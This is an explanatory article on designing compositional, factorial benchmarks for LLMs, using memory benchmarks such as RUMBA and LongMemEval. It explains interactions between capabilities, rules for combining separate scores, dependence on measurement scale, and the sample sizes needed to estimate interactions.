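# Compositional benchmark design: testing how AI capabilities work in combination

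## What is a compositional benchmark?

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A compositional benchmark tests a system's capabilities in combination as well as one at a time. A capability here means a kind of task that a system can do more or less well, such as arithmetic or recalling a fact from a conversation. An ordinary benchmark for a chat assistant might test memory with one set of questions and arithmetic with another. A compositional benchmark adds questions that need both, and is organized so that evaluators can compare scores on the combined questions with scores on the separate ones. The strictest version is the factorial taxonomy, in which the designer combines every property of interest with every other and includes questions for each meaningful combination.

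Compositional benchmarks mostly test large language models (LLMs), the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They differ from tests of compositional generalisation, an older subject in which researchers train a model on some arrangements of familiar parts, such as the commands "jump" and "walk twice", and check whether it can handle an arrangement missing from its training, such as "jump twice". A compositional benchmark usually tests a finished model whose training data the evaluator cannot inspect, so it measures how well the model handles a combination, whether or not that combination is new to the model.

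### From a score to a claim

A developer who reports that a model solved 90% of a set of school maths problems usually wants the score to support a broader conclusion about the model's mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In its example, the maths benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning that an answer counts only if it equals the reference answer. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon.

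A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions of its kind. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy only covers more questions of the same sort, so it takes a further inference to conclude that a model has a capability. LLM researchers often skip that inference and report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

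That inference is shaky because few questions need just one capability. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 61.2% are designed to measure a composite capability. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, include recognising what the user intends and producing correctly structured output. Some benchmarks also require skills that nobody intended to measure. About a fifth (21.1%) require a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model, and in commonsense reasoning tasks it is difficult to separate reasoning from what the model already knows. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the sub-components separately and testing the unintended skills on their own.

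This is good advice, but a compositional benchmark must also test how the parts work together. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, point out that when a model fails a reasoning task, the fault may lie in its reasoning, in its memory or attention, or in the coordination between them. They call most benchmark scores "descriptive but not diagnostic". Separate tests can check the individual parts, but testing coordination takes tasks that require it.

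### Component tests, combined tasks and cells

*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina et al., 2026), a benchmark of conversational memory, tests how well an assistant uses what a user told it in earlier chats, in Russian and in an aligned English translation. One sample question illustrates the vocabulary. The user first mentions buying four violets. Later, one violet dies, a friend, Lena, gives the user one of her two ficuses, and the user's grandmother gives the user two aloes. Later still, the grandmother gives Lena two snake plants. The assistant must work out how many more plants the user has than Lena. The user has 4 − 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 and Lena has 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, so the answer is three.

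This is a combined task, meaning one that requires two or more of the capabilities under study. Here the model has to recall facts from several points in the conversation, keep track of changes and do arithmetic. A component test requires one capability and keeps the others easy or absent. For example, an evaluator could test recall by asking how many violets the user bought, or test arithmetic by asking for 4 − 1 + 1 + 2 without the conversation. All of these questions also require reading, but a designer who takes reading for granted does not count it among the capabilities under study, so what counts as a component depends partly on the purpose of the test.

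A factor is a property that the designer varies, and its levels are the values it takes. One factor in RUMBA is the number of sessions that hold the evidence (one or several), where a session is one day's interaction with the assistant. Another is whether answering requires understanding when things happened (temporal or atemporal). A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, together with the questions that belong to it. Two factors with two levels each give four cells, and each of RUMBA's 1,543 questions falls into one of them. The table shows the size of each cell and a sample question that fits it under RUMBA's definitions.

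| Evidence in | Atemporal | Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| One session | "What's my dog's name?" (678 questions) | "Where did I work on July 15?" (261 questions) |
| Several sessions | "What do I like about my job?" (450 questions) | "How many times did I see my nephew while painting the walls?" (154 questions) |

Moving down a column changes only the number of sessions, and moving along a row changes only the temporal factor. An evaluator can therefore measure how much performance drops when evidence is spread over several sessions, both for questions where time matters and for questions where it doesn't, and check whether the drop is the same.

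### Flat, labelled and factorial taxonomies

Most benchmarks of conversational memory lack such a grid and use a flat taxonomy, which gives each question exactly one type. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark of long machine-generated conversations that human annotators checked and edited. Its questions come in five types: single-hop (one fact), multi-hop (several pieces of evidence), temporal, commonsense or world knowledge, and adversarial. LoCoMo is still in use. *ContextFact* (November 2026), a paper on memory for chat agents, leaves out the adversarial questions and reports results on 1,540 others: 841 single-hop, 321 temporal, 282 multi-hop and 96 open-domain.

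"Temporal" and "multi-hop" are separate types in that list, although a question can be both. *SGMem* (2025) reproduces a LoCoMo question about which country someone called Jolene was in during the last week of August 2023. Its type is temporal reasoning, and would be whether the answer is in one remark or has to be pieced together from several.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the same feature, and its effect on the results is easier to see there. The benchmark has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant, which test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and declining to answer when the history holds no answer. The main types are single-session (156 questions, in three varieties), multi-session (133), temporal reasoning (133) and knowledge update (78). To test the last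 ability, the designers reworked 30 questions so that they rest on a false premise. Most of the 500 questions need evidence from more than one session, and some from as many as six, though only 133 are labelled multi-session. If a model does worse on the temporal type than on the single-session types, the cause may be the dates, the scattering of the evidence, or the combination of the two, and the scores by type cannot separate these explanations.

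The designers had good reasons to use a flat scheme. It is simple to explain, gives each type a decent number of questions, and meets their goal of covering abilities that earlier benchmarks had neglected. Wu and colleagues also recorded where the evidence for each answer is, so a later analyst could count the sessions containing evidence for each temporal question and add the missing information.

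Doing so would turn the flat scheme into a labelled one, in which a question can carry any number of tags. BenchHub, introduced in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, pools 54 existing benchmarks, with 839,000 samples in 10 languages, and tags every sample this way with attributes such as domain, skill and format. Users can then see what a benchmark contains and assemble test sets for their own purposes. Model rankings can shift when users reweight or resample the mix.

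Labels added afterwards can only describe the questions that already exist. Some combinations of properties may be rare or missing, and if two properties always occur together, labels can't separate their effects. Bean and colleagues give an example, which they use to make a point about sampling. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Even if every AIME problem were tagged for mathematical difficulty and size of numbers, there would be almost no hard problems with large numbers. This gap matters because LLMs struggle with larger numbers.

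In a factorial taxonomy the designer starts from the grid and writes questions to fill it. Take the RUMBA question "What do I like about my job?" In LoCoMo it would presumably be multi-hop, and in LongMemEval multi-session, and the classification would stop there. In RUMBA it has a value on each of three axes:

- On the semantic axis, which records what kind of operation the question needs, it is a static user fact. RUMBA uses this type for facts that never change during the conversations, and for several facts that add to one another without conflict.
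- On the axis for sessions it is multi-session. The user might have praised the colleagues one day and the short commute on another, and a full answer needs both.
- On the axis for time it is atemporal, since nothing in the answer depends on dates.

Each of these values can be changed to produce a related question. If all the praise had come on one day, the question would be single-session but otherwise the same. If the user had later complained that the commute had become unbearable, the question would belong to the updated-information type, because the model would have to discard the old fact. When a model answers the original question correctly but fails the updated version, the evaluator has a fairly specific idea of where to look for the cause.

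The third neighbour, a temporal version of the same question, shows that RUMBA's crossing is incomplete. Shevtsova and colleagues describe the scheme as 17 semantic types by two by two, which would make 68 cells. But their detailed list classes eleven types as non-temporal and five as temporal, and reserves one for questions that have no answer in the dialogue. "What did I like about my job in March?" would therefore change from a static-fact question to a date-extraction question. By these definitions, roughly half of the 68 cells must be empty. Some of the crossing remains at a coarser level, because arithmetic, comparison and a few other operations appear in both plain and time-dependent forms, and the two factors in the table above do cross completely. Some gaps are also unavoidable, so a factorial taxonomy aims to cover every meaningful combination rather than every conceivable one.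 For example, RUMBA defines causal questions as ones whose cause and effect appear in different sessions, which rules out single-session causal questions.

### What "combination" can mean

Designers use "compositional" for at least three different demands on a model, and a grid of cells does not by itself show which of these a benchmark tests.

Sometimes one skill needs the result of a different skill. In another RUMBA sample, the user mentions on 15 November that Vasya and Petya came over, and on 17 November that "my birthday was the day before yesterday". The question is who came over on the birthday. The model has to work out the date of the birthday and then use it to find the visitors. If it gets the date wrong, it will look for visitors on the wrong day, however good it is at looking things up. An evaluator can check whether the wrong date caused a failure by supplying the correct one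 and seeing whether the model then names the right visitors.

In other tasks, the model needs two skills at once, and neither produces the input for the other. For example, a user says "I professionally study German folklore" and later asks, "Am I a Germanist?" To answer, the model must recall the earlier remark and know what a Germanist is. The evaluator can test each skill separately by asking what the user studies and what "Germanist" means.

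The remaining case is a single skill under a harder condition, such as a longer text. Handling length can't be tested without a task, so there is no second capability to test separately, and an evaluator can only keep the task fixed and vary the condition. Wu and colleagues did this with LongMemEval. They asked models the same questions once with only the sessions that contained the evidence, and once with those sessions inside a history of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, fell from 87.0% correct to 60.6%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model of the same year, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

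They ran both conditions again with a prompting technique called Chain-of-Note, in which the model writes notes on the material before it answers. This made a small crossed test of two history lengths, with and without notes. GPT-4o gained 5.4 points on the short histories and 3.4 on the long ones. Llama 3.1 70B gained 10.4 points on the short histories and lost 4.8 on the long ones. The loss is 24 questions out of 500 and could partly be noise, but the gain of 52 questions on the short histories did not carry over to the long ones.

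## Why can separate scores not show how capabilities combine?

Wu and colleagues needed a crossed test to discover that notes and long histories combined badly for Llama. The general argument for testing combinations has three premises:

1. The tasks that people give AI systems usually need several capabilities at once.
2. Accuracy on the separate capabilities does not determine accuracy on the combination.
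3. An evaluator who wants to get from the separate scores to the combined one therefore needs a rule of combination, and only results on combined tasks can show whether the rule is right.

Few people would dispute that real tasks are mixed. The more contentious claim is that separate scores leave the combined score open.

### The missing fourth score

Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly when the conversation history is short and the questions don't require temporal reasoning. It gets 90% when only the history is long, and 85% when only temporal reasoning is added. Nobody has tested it on questions that require temporal reasoning over a long history.

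| | Atemporal | Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 95% | 85% |
| Long history | 90% | ? |

The long history lowers the score by 5 points and temporal reasoning lowers it by 10, so adding the losses gives 80% for the combination. But the true score could be 50%. If the history is long but the question needs no temporal reasoning, the assistant may only have to find one remark. If the question needs temporal reasoning but the history is short, the assistant can go through every remark in order. With both difficulties, it has to find all the relevant remarks among many others and then order them, and missing one can change the answer. The true score could also be 88%, for instance if long histories tend to mention the same date several times, which would make temporal questions a little easier.

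Statisticians call a quantity "not identified" when different values of it fit the available data equally well. The missing score is not identified by the other three. Asking a million more questions in each of the tested cells would make the estimates of 95%, 90% and 85% more precise, but would not narrow down the missing score.

The interaction measures how far the combined score departs from the sum of the separate losses. Write Y for the score in a cell, with a first subscript of 1 if the history is long and a second subscript of 1 if the question is temporal. Then:

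Interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The interaction equals (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀), which is the effect of a long history on temporal questions minus its effect on other questions. If the combined score is 50%, the interaction is 50 − 90 − 85 + 95 = −30 points, because the long history lowers the score by 35 points on temporal questions and by only 5 on the others. The interaction is zero if the combined score is 80%, and +8 points if it is 88%. Because the formula includes Y₁₁, calculating the interaction requires testing the combination.

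An experiment in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows that components can score well separately and still fail in combination. The researchers kept the weights of small language models fixed and trained short blocks of input vectors, each of which made the model perform one operation on a string of digits. One block shifted the digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. When the researchers trained a block alongside the partner blocks it would later work with, the model performed both operations correctly in a median of 98.0% of cases on one base model and 95.3% on another. They then replaced the partners with blocks trained independently to do the same operations. Each replacement scored at least 90% on its own, but the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

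Components with high separate scores can combine almost perfectly or hardly at all, so good components don't guarantee a good combination. The setting is artificial, though, and the researchers added the replacement test after seeing their earlier results. The experiment also doesn't show how often the ordinary capabilities of a large model clash like this.

### Rules of combination

An evaluator who has only separate scores must assume a rule for combining them, and several rules are reasonable. The table applies four of them to the example and to a weaker assistant. The weaker assistant also scores 95% with neither difficulty, but it scores 60% with a long history and 50% on temporal questions.

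| Rule | Scores of 90% and 85% | Scores of 60% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Added losses | 80% | 15% |
| Product of the two scores | 76.5% | 30% |
| Minimum of the two scores | 85% | 50% |
| Compensation (here, the average) | 87.5% | 55% |

The rules differ by up to 11 points for the stronger assistant and up to 40 for the weaker one. The choice of rule therefore matters most for systems that are neither very good nor very bad at the components.

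Adding the losses is correct if the long history and the dates cause the assistant to fail different questions. The minimum is correct if the assistant would fail every question affected by the long history anyway because of the dates. The weaker capability then sets the limit, but whether language models behave this way has to be tested. Compensation means that a strong capability partly makes up for a weak one. For example, an assistant with a poor sense of elapsed time but reliable arithmetic might subtract one date from another. Compensation has no standard formula, and the average in the table is only the simplest choice.

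The product of two separate accuracies equals the combined accuracy if the two kinds of failure are independent and either one ruins the answer. Researchers often use this product as a baseline. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) chained pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to one was a number in the other, and used the product as the expected score. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also used it, and counted a pair of digit skills as interfering if their combined accuracy was significantly below the product.

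In the example, though, the product counts some failures twice. The assistant gets 5% of questions wrong even when they have neither difficulty, and the 90% and 85% scores both already reflect those failures. Scaling the 95% baseline by each difficulty's relative effect gives 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) × (0.85/0.95) = 80.5%, instead of 76.5%.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because some items are harder than others in every respect. Suppose a model always solves both parts of four-fifths of the items, and on the remaining fifth has a 50% chance on one part and a 25% chance on the other. Its separate scores are 90% and 85%, which multiply to 76.5%. Yet even if success on one part of an item has no effect on the other, the model solves both parts of 82.5% of items. An evaluator who used 76.5% as the baseline would take this result as evidence that the model combines its capabilities unusually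 well. If combining them did hurt performance, the evaluator could miss a loss of up to 6 points.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) illustrates how strongly failures can cluster. In its experiments, copies of a language model played Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and inferred what their teammates believed. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate 32% of the time when it had evidence to use. If the errors were independent, all three observers of a teammate would be wrong about 3.4% of the time, but they were all wrong 16% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had an error rate of 11%, and all three observers were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 0.15% expected if errors were independent. The observers were copies of one model doing the same task, so their errors probably overlap more than those of two different capabilities would.

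The rule for how skills combine also matters when researchers work backwards from scores on mixed tasks to separate skills. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs a theory of capability, applied two statistical models to the same test results from seven open LLMs. It assumed that an LLM answers an item correctly only if it has mastered every skill the item requires. One statistical model also included world knowledge as a separate skill, and it gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning because some of the failures could be attributed to missing knowledge.

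### Solving two items and solving one combined task

Probability theory limits how often two events can occur together, even if nothing is known about how they are related. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one test and 85 of 100 on another, and an evaluator pairs up the questions. The model fails 10 questions on the first test and 15 on the second. If no pair contains two failures, then 25 pairs contain one, and the model gets both questions right in 75% of pairs. If the failures overlap as much as possible, only 15 pairs contain a failure, and the figure is 85%. In general, for success rates p and q, the share of pairs with both right lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q.

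The limits of 75% and 85% apply to pairs of items that the model answers separately. A temporal question about a long history is a different item, with its own prompt and its own sources of error, so a score outside that range, such as 50% or 88%, doesn't break any law of probability.

One reason is that a combined task can include a step that no component test covers. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) broke maths problems into intermediate steps and tested models on each step alone and on the whole problem. They did not separately test the final step, which combines the intermediate results, because it would have given away the answer. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts. For two items with success rates of 100%, the probability limits would allow only a combined rate of 100%, but the model failed the whole problem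 in all eight attempts, even though the researchers had given it the answers to both steps.

The surrounding text can also change how well a model does on one part of a task. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired unrelated maths problems and measured how often four DeepSeek models solved the later one in at least one of several attempts. The average was 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing about the earlier problem, 57.2% when it contained that problem's answer, and 58.3% when it contained the reasoning as well. The instructions also differed between the prompts, so the earlier answer may not be what helped. Either way, the later problem had no single success rate that an evaluator could have put into a formula.

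The scoring rule also matters when a model gets several attempts. An evaluator may count a combined task as solved only if a single attempt gets every part right, so solving the parts in different attempts doesn't count. If a model has an independent 30% chance of solving each of two parts, whether they are tested separately or together, then with eight attempts at each part separately, it has a 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, chance of solving each one at least once. Each attempt at the combined task has a 9% chance of getting both parts right, so the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.91⁸, or about 53%. The combined score is 41 points lower than the separate scores even though the parts do not interfere with each other.

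### Varying one factor at a time

An evaluator gets the scores of 95%, 90% and 85% by starting from an easy condition and changing one factor at a time. Statisticians have criticised this method for a century. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Ronald Fisher called the common advice to ask nature one question at a time "wholly mistaken". He thought that the effect of one treatment often cannot be settled without looking at another, and that large experiments which vary several factors are more efficient than simple ones.

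Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, illustrated the problem with a crop that is new to a country. One researcher looks for the best fertilizer using a single variety, while another looks for the best variety using a single level of fertilizer. After three years the second researcher announces that a different variety is better, and nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. The fertilizer researcher can reply that the variety trials used a level of fertilizer that farmers will no longer use. If they had tested every variety with every level of fertilizer, they could have settled both points, and every plot would have contributed to both comparisons.

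Yates also worked through a real experiment on peas. The total yields from equal sets of plots were 317.3 pounds with no fertilizer, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds on plots without potash and only 19.6 on plots with it. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 19.6 − 47.8 = −28.2 pounds (Yates halves this figure by convention). It was not statistically significant, but if it was real, a researcher who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have concluded that nitrogen made little difference.

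Changing one factor at a time is sometimes good enough. Yates accepted the assumption that factors are independent in some manufacturing research, such as cotton-spinning experiments, but rejected it for biology. Bettonvil's *Full Screening Another View at One-Factor-at-a-Time Designs* showed that a variant of the method is extremely efficient when no effect is negative and only a few are large. Ten factors with two levels each have 1,023 possible main effects and interactions, and if exactly one of them is positive and the rest are zero, the variant finds it in 12 observations. For AI systems, one-at-a-time tests are also adequate when the evaluator only wants to know about single difficulties, or wants to find a plainly missing capability before spending money on testing combinations. They are a poor guide when several difficulties will occur together in use and nobody has checked that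 their effects are additive.

### Averages can hide interactions

Even a crossed test can fail to show how capabilities combine if the evaluator reports only separate averages for each factor. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on short and long histories, with and without a note-taking prompt. The notes might distract the assistant on short histories and help it on long ones, or neither factor might make any difference. Both results can produce the same separate averages.

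| | Notes help only on long histories | No effect of either factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, no notes | 90% | 70% |
| Short history, notes | 50% | 70% |
| Long history, no notes | 50% | 70% |
| Long history, notes | 90% | 70% |

If each cell has the same number of questions, the average in both versions is 70% for short histories, long histories, questions with notes and questions without. A report that gives only these averages would be identical for the two versions. But the interaction is 90 − 50 − 50 + 90 = 80 points in the left-hand column and zero in the other. A developer who knew the four scores in the left-hand column could get 90% on both short and long histories by turning the notes on only for long ones.

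Real results can show a similar pattern, though less neatly. In the LongMemEval test, the notes raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 10.4 points on short histories and lowered it by 4.8 points on long ones. The main effect is the average of the two, a gain of 2.8 points, which would look like a mild reason to use notes. The interaction is −4.8 − 10.4 = −15.2 points. For GPT-4o, which gained in both conditions, the interaction is only −2 points, so the average is a fair summary.

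### Interactions depend on the scale

An interaction is a comparison of differences, so its size depends on how the evaluator measures them. With the four scores 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%, a long history lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on both atemporal questions (95% to 90%) and temporal questions (85% to 80%), so there is no interaction. But the relative increase in errors differs. A long history doubles the error rate on atemporal questions, from 5% to 10%, and raises it by only a third on temporal questions, from 15% to 20%. By that measure, a long history does much less harm on temporal questions.

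Many statistical models use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale too, the long history does less harm to temporal questions, and the interaction is positive. The combined score that would show no interaction is 72.9% in log-odds, compared with 80% in points and 80.5% in ratios of accuracy. Yates made a related point about the fertilizer data, saying that the additive law is "provisionally imposed by the statistician and is not implicit in the data".

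The choice of scale can reverse a practical conclusion. In *Issues With Interactions*, Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulated a company that offers mentoring to reduce resignations. Mentoring cut the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The on-site reduction is larger in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but the remote reduction is larger as a proportion (76% against 30%) and in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan conclude that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible during the period studied should compare the number prevented in each group, and offer the mentoring on site.

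Some interactions remain under any change of scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered memory experiments in which researchers measure the probability of a correct answer but want to draw conclusions about something unobserved, such as the quality of a memory. If they know only that better memories produce more correct answers, they can interpret only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes with the level of the other factor. This is because stretching or squeezing the scale can remove any other interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, reported that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of this 33 years later.

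In the assistant example, the 88% result is a crossover because a long history lowers the score on atemporal questions but raises it on temporal ones. With the 50% result, a long history lowers both scores, so there is no crossover. The interaction is still large and negative when measured in points, ratios or log-odds, but a scale that stretched the distance between 90% and 95% enough would remove it. This limits what an evaluator can infer about the model's inner workings, but it doesn't change the practical finding that the assistant gets half of the combined questions wrong.

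Interactions measured in percentage points are easy to misread when some scores are near 100%. Suppose a long history lowers the log-odds of success by one unit on every kind of question. Accuracy might then fall from 98.2% to 95.3% on easy questions and from 73.1% to 50.0% on harder ones. That is an interaction of about −20 percentage points, even though there is no interaction in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan show with simulated data that a cap on the scale has a similar effect, making two groups with the same underlying trend appear to respond differently. A benchmark designer can reduce the problem by choosing questions hard enough to keep scores in the easiest cell well below 100%, and by publishing all the cell scores so that others can try a different scale.

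### Two objections

One objection is that all testing relies on extrapolation. A test that combines different history lengths with temporal reasoning questions covers only some lengths and questions, and it does not show what happens when the user also switches languages halfway through. If separate scores are inadequate because they leave a combination untested, every benchmark is inadequate for the same reason.

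This is correct, but the two kinds of extrapolation have different support. When an evaluator draws questions at random from a cell, they can use statistical theory to estimate how far the score is likely to be from the cell's true rate, and the likely error shrinks as the sample grows. When an evaluator infers an untested cell from its neighbours, the error depends on the interaction, and asking more questions in the neighbouring cells doesn't reduce it. Yates accepted that nobody could test every variety of a crop with every fertilizer. He recommended testing a representative selection of varieties. If no large differences appeared, the experimenter could extrapolate from those observed combinations and conclude that large differences were unlikely elsewhere.

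The other objection is that separate scores are enough if we assume by default that a system good at two skills can combine them. Employers don't test every combination of skills when hiring an accountant. If a candidate is good at tax law and at spreadsheets, they can reasonably expect competent tax spreadsheets. General ability also helps predict how well many AI systems will perform. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability score for each model predicts benchmark scores well, with exceptions for specialised models.

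A default rule for predicting combined performance from separate scores gives a useful prediction to compare results against. If the rule has held up on similar combinations for similar models, it may be a good enough guess for the next one. But only results on combined tasks can show whether it has held up. Experience with people is not a safe guide to how models will do. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested both on problems that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. Non-expert humans solved the whole problem about as often as they solved both steps separately, whereas every LLM did substantially better on the separate steps.

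No single rule fits all LLMs, either. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, most models scored noticeably below the product of their separate scores, and the gap was larger for smaller, cheaper and maths-specialised models. *STaD* (2026) also found that tests of isolated skills systematically overestimate how well models reason when they must use the same skills together. If a default rule mostly errs in one direction, its errors won't cancel out over many combinations, and an evaluator who relies on it will tend to approve systems that are worse than they appear.

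## How is a factorial taxonomy built and scored?

An evaluator who wants to know how two difficulties combine needs questions in every cell, and questions in different cells should differ only in the factors under study. Building and scoring such a benchmark takes seven steps:

1. Choose the factors.
2. Define the levels clearly enough for annotators to apply them.
3. Strike out combinations that cannot occur.
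4. Write questions that differ only in the intended factor.
5. Balance the number of questions across the cells.
6. Have people check the questions, answers and labels.
7. Score the answers, then estimate main effects and interactions.

Shevtsova and colleagues described how RUMBA was made in enough detail to follow the process through these steps, including some where it departs from the ideal.

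### Factors, levels and possible cells

A designer has to be selective about factors because each one multiplies the number of cells in the grid. Even a factor with two levels doubles it. Good candidates are properties that vary in real use and might change the effect of other properties. Shevtsova and colleagues chose their factors partly by observing how people used a deployed assistant, including how they stored, corrected and deleted memories. The chosen factors were semantic type (17 levels), number of sessions (two levels) and whether time matters (two levels).

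They recorded one more property as a tag instead of a factor. The evidence for a temporal question can give the time explicitly ("on July 15"), implicitly ("yesterday") or not at all, in which case the model has to use the date of the session. Of the 415 temporal questions, 102 have explicit evidence, 69 implicit and 244 neither. Making this property a factor would have required filling every temporal cell three times.

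Of the 68 nominal cells, at most 36 can hold a question. The eleven atemporal types and the five temporal ones can fill two cells each (one session or several), which makes 32. Abstention questions, which have no answer in the dialogue, could in principle fill four more, one for each combination of sessions and time. The count of 36 is generous because it is unclear how to count evidence sessions for a question that has no evidence.

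The questions are spread unevenly across these cells, as the totals for groups of types show. The ranges in the table depend on how many abstention questions count as temporal.

| Group of types | Types | Possible cells | Questions | Average per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atemporal extraction | 5 | 10 | 825–979 | 83–98 |
| Date extraction | 1 | 2 | 100–254 | 50–127 |
| Atemporal reasoning | 6 | 12 | 149 | 12 |
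| Temporal reasoning | 4 | 8 | 161 | 20 |
| Abstention | 1 | 4 | 154 | 39 |

Shevtsova and colleagues acknowledge that extraction questions dominate RUMBA and that complex reasoning is underrepresented. An evaluator could use RUMBA to measure how well a model recalls stable facts from one session, but it has only about a dozen questions on, for example, comparing things mentioned in different sessions.

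Extraction and reasoning are groups of types on the semantic axis, not levels of a separate factor, so RUMBA does not systematically pair an extraction question with a reasoning question about the same fact. In one sample dialogue, the user mentions that their mother has only one sister, Lera. The question is who Lera is to the user, and the model has to infer that she is an aunt. The matching extraction question would be "What is my mother's sister called?" Without such pairs, a lower reasoning score could mean that the facts behind the reasoning questions were harder to find.

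### Writing and checking the questions

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they baked a pie for a neighbour on 28 October, then muffins on 3 November and a charlotte on 5 November, both for the same party. The designer can put these remarks in one session or spread them over three. The question can be "What did I bake for the party?", which does not depend on dates, or "What did I bake in November?", which does. This gives four versions with the same remarks and the same answer, muffins and a charlotte. If a model does worse when the remarks are spread out, the difficulty of the facts cannot be the reason.

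Without matching, questions can easily differ in two ways at once. A multi-session question needs at least two facts, while a single-session question may need only one. Going from "What's my dog's name?" to "What do I like about my job?" therefore increases both the number of sessions and the number of facts.

RUMBA uses a matrix of the question types that each dialogue must include, so every dialogue has a variety of questions, but not matched versions of the same question. Its 26 contributors wrote the user's side of 85 dialogues by hand, and GigaChat, a Russian-language model, generated the assistant's replies. Each dialogue has 12 to 85 sessions and 14 to 22 questions, and took about two working days to write and check. All the questions about a dialogue use the same history, which averages about 340,000 characters, so single-session questions do not have the advantage of a shorter text.

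Labels need as much checking as answers, because a question in the wrong cell distorts the comparison. In RUMBA, the dialogue writers first reviewed one another's work. GigaChat then marked the utterances that seemed relevant to each question, and human validators checked that the answer was in the designated sessions and nowhere else. This check matters especially for the session factor, because a multi-session question becomes a single-session one if the user later repeats all the evidence in one place. Finally, three people who had not yet reviewed the dialogue checked it.

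To score a system, Shevtsova and colleagues give it either the whole dialogue or the ten most relevant memories retrieved from that dialogue. An AI judge compares the system's answer with a reference answer and grades it as wrong, incomplete, correct, or correct with unsupported extra details. The last two grades count as correct.

The analyst can then calculate a score for each cell. The main effect of sessions is the average of their effects on temporal and atemporal questions, and the interaction is the difference between those two effects.

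### How many questions does an interaction need?

If RUMBA's 1,543 questions were spread evenly over 68 cells, each cell would have about 23, which is far too few to estimate an interaction.

The sampling variance of an accuracy p, measured on n independent questions, is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.25/n at 50% accuracy. An interaction adds and subtracts four such scores, and their variances add regardless of sign, so its variance is 1/n and its standard error is 1/√n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 23 questions per cell, that is plus or minus 41 points, so even an estimate of −30 points would be compatible with no interaction.

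Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes (1.96/0.05)² questions per cell, which is about 1,540, or about 6,150 across the four cells. At RUMBA's rate of 18 questions and two working days per dialogue, writing and checking them would take about 680 working days. A main effect needs only a quarter as many questions for the same precision. It averages two differences instead of subtracting one from the other, so its interval is half as wide with the same number of questions.

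Even with 1,540 questions per cell, the estimate of a 5-point interaction would fall short of significance about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula that also accounts for the desired chance of detection. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction, the same reasoning gives about 3,140 questions per cell.

Merging the semantic types puts more questions in each combination. RUMBA's four combinations of sessions and time then contain 678, 261, 450 and 154 questions. At 50% accuracy, the interval for the interaction is plus or minus 11.6 points, compared with 10.0 if the same questions were divided equally. The smallest combination limits the precision, so the 1,543 questions are only as informative as about 1,140 divided equally.

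The usual formula for confidence intervals is also unreliable for small cells. If a model answers all 23 questions in a cell correctly, the estimated variance, p(1 − p)/n, is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 86% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. The Bayesian approach extends easily to interactions, because the analyst can repeatedly draw a plausible accuracy for each cell and calculate the interaction from each set of draws.

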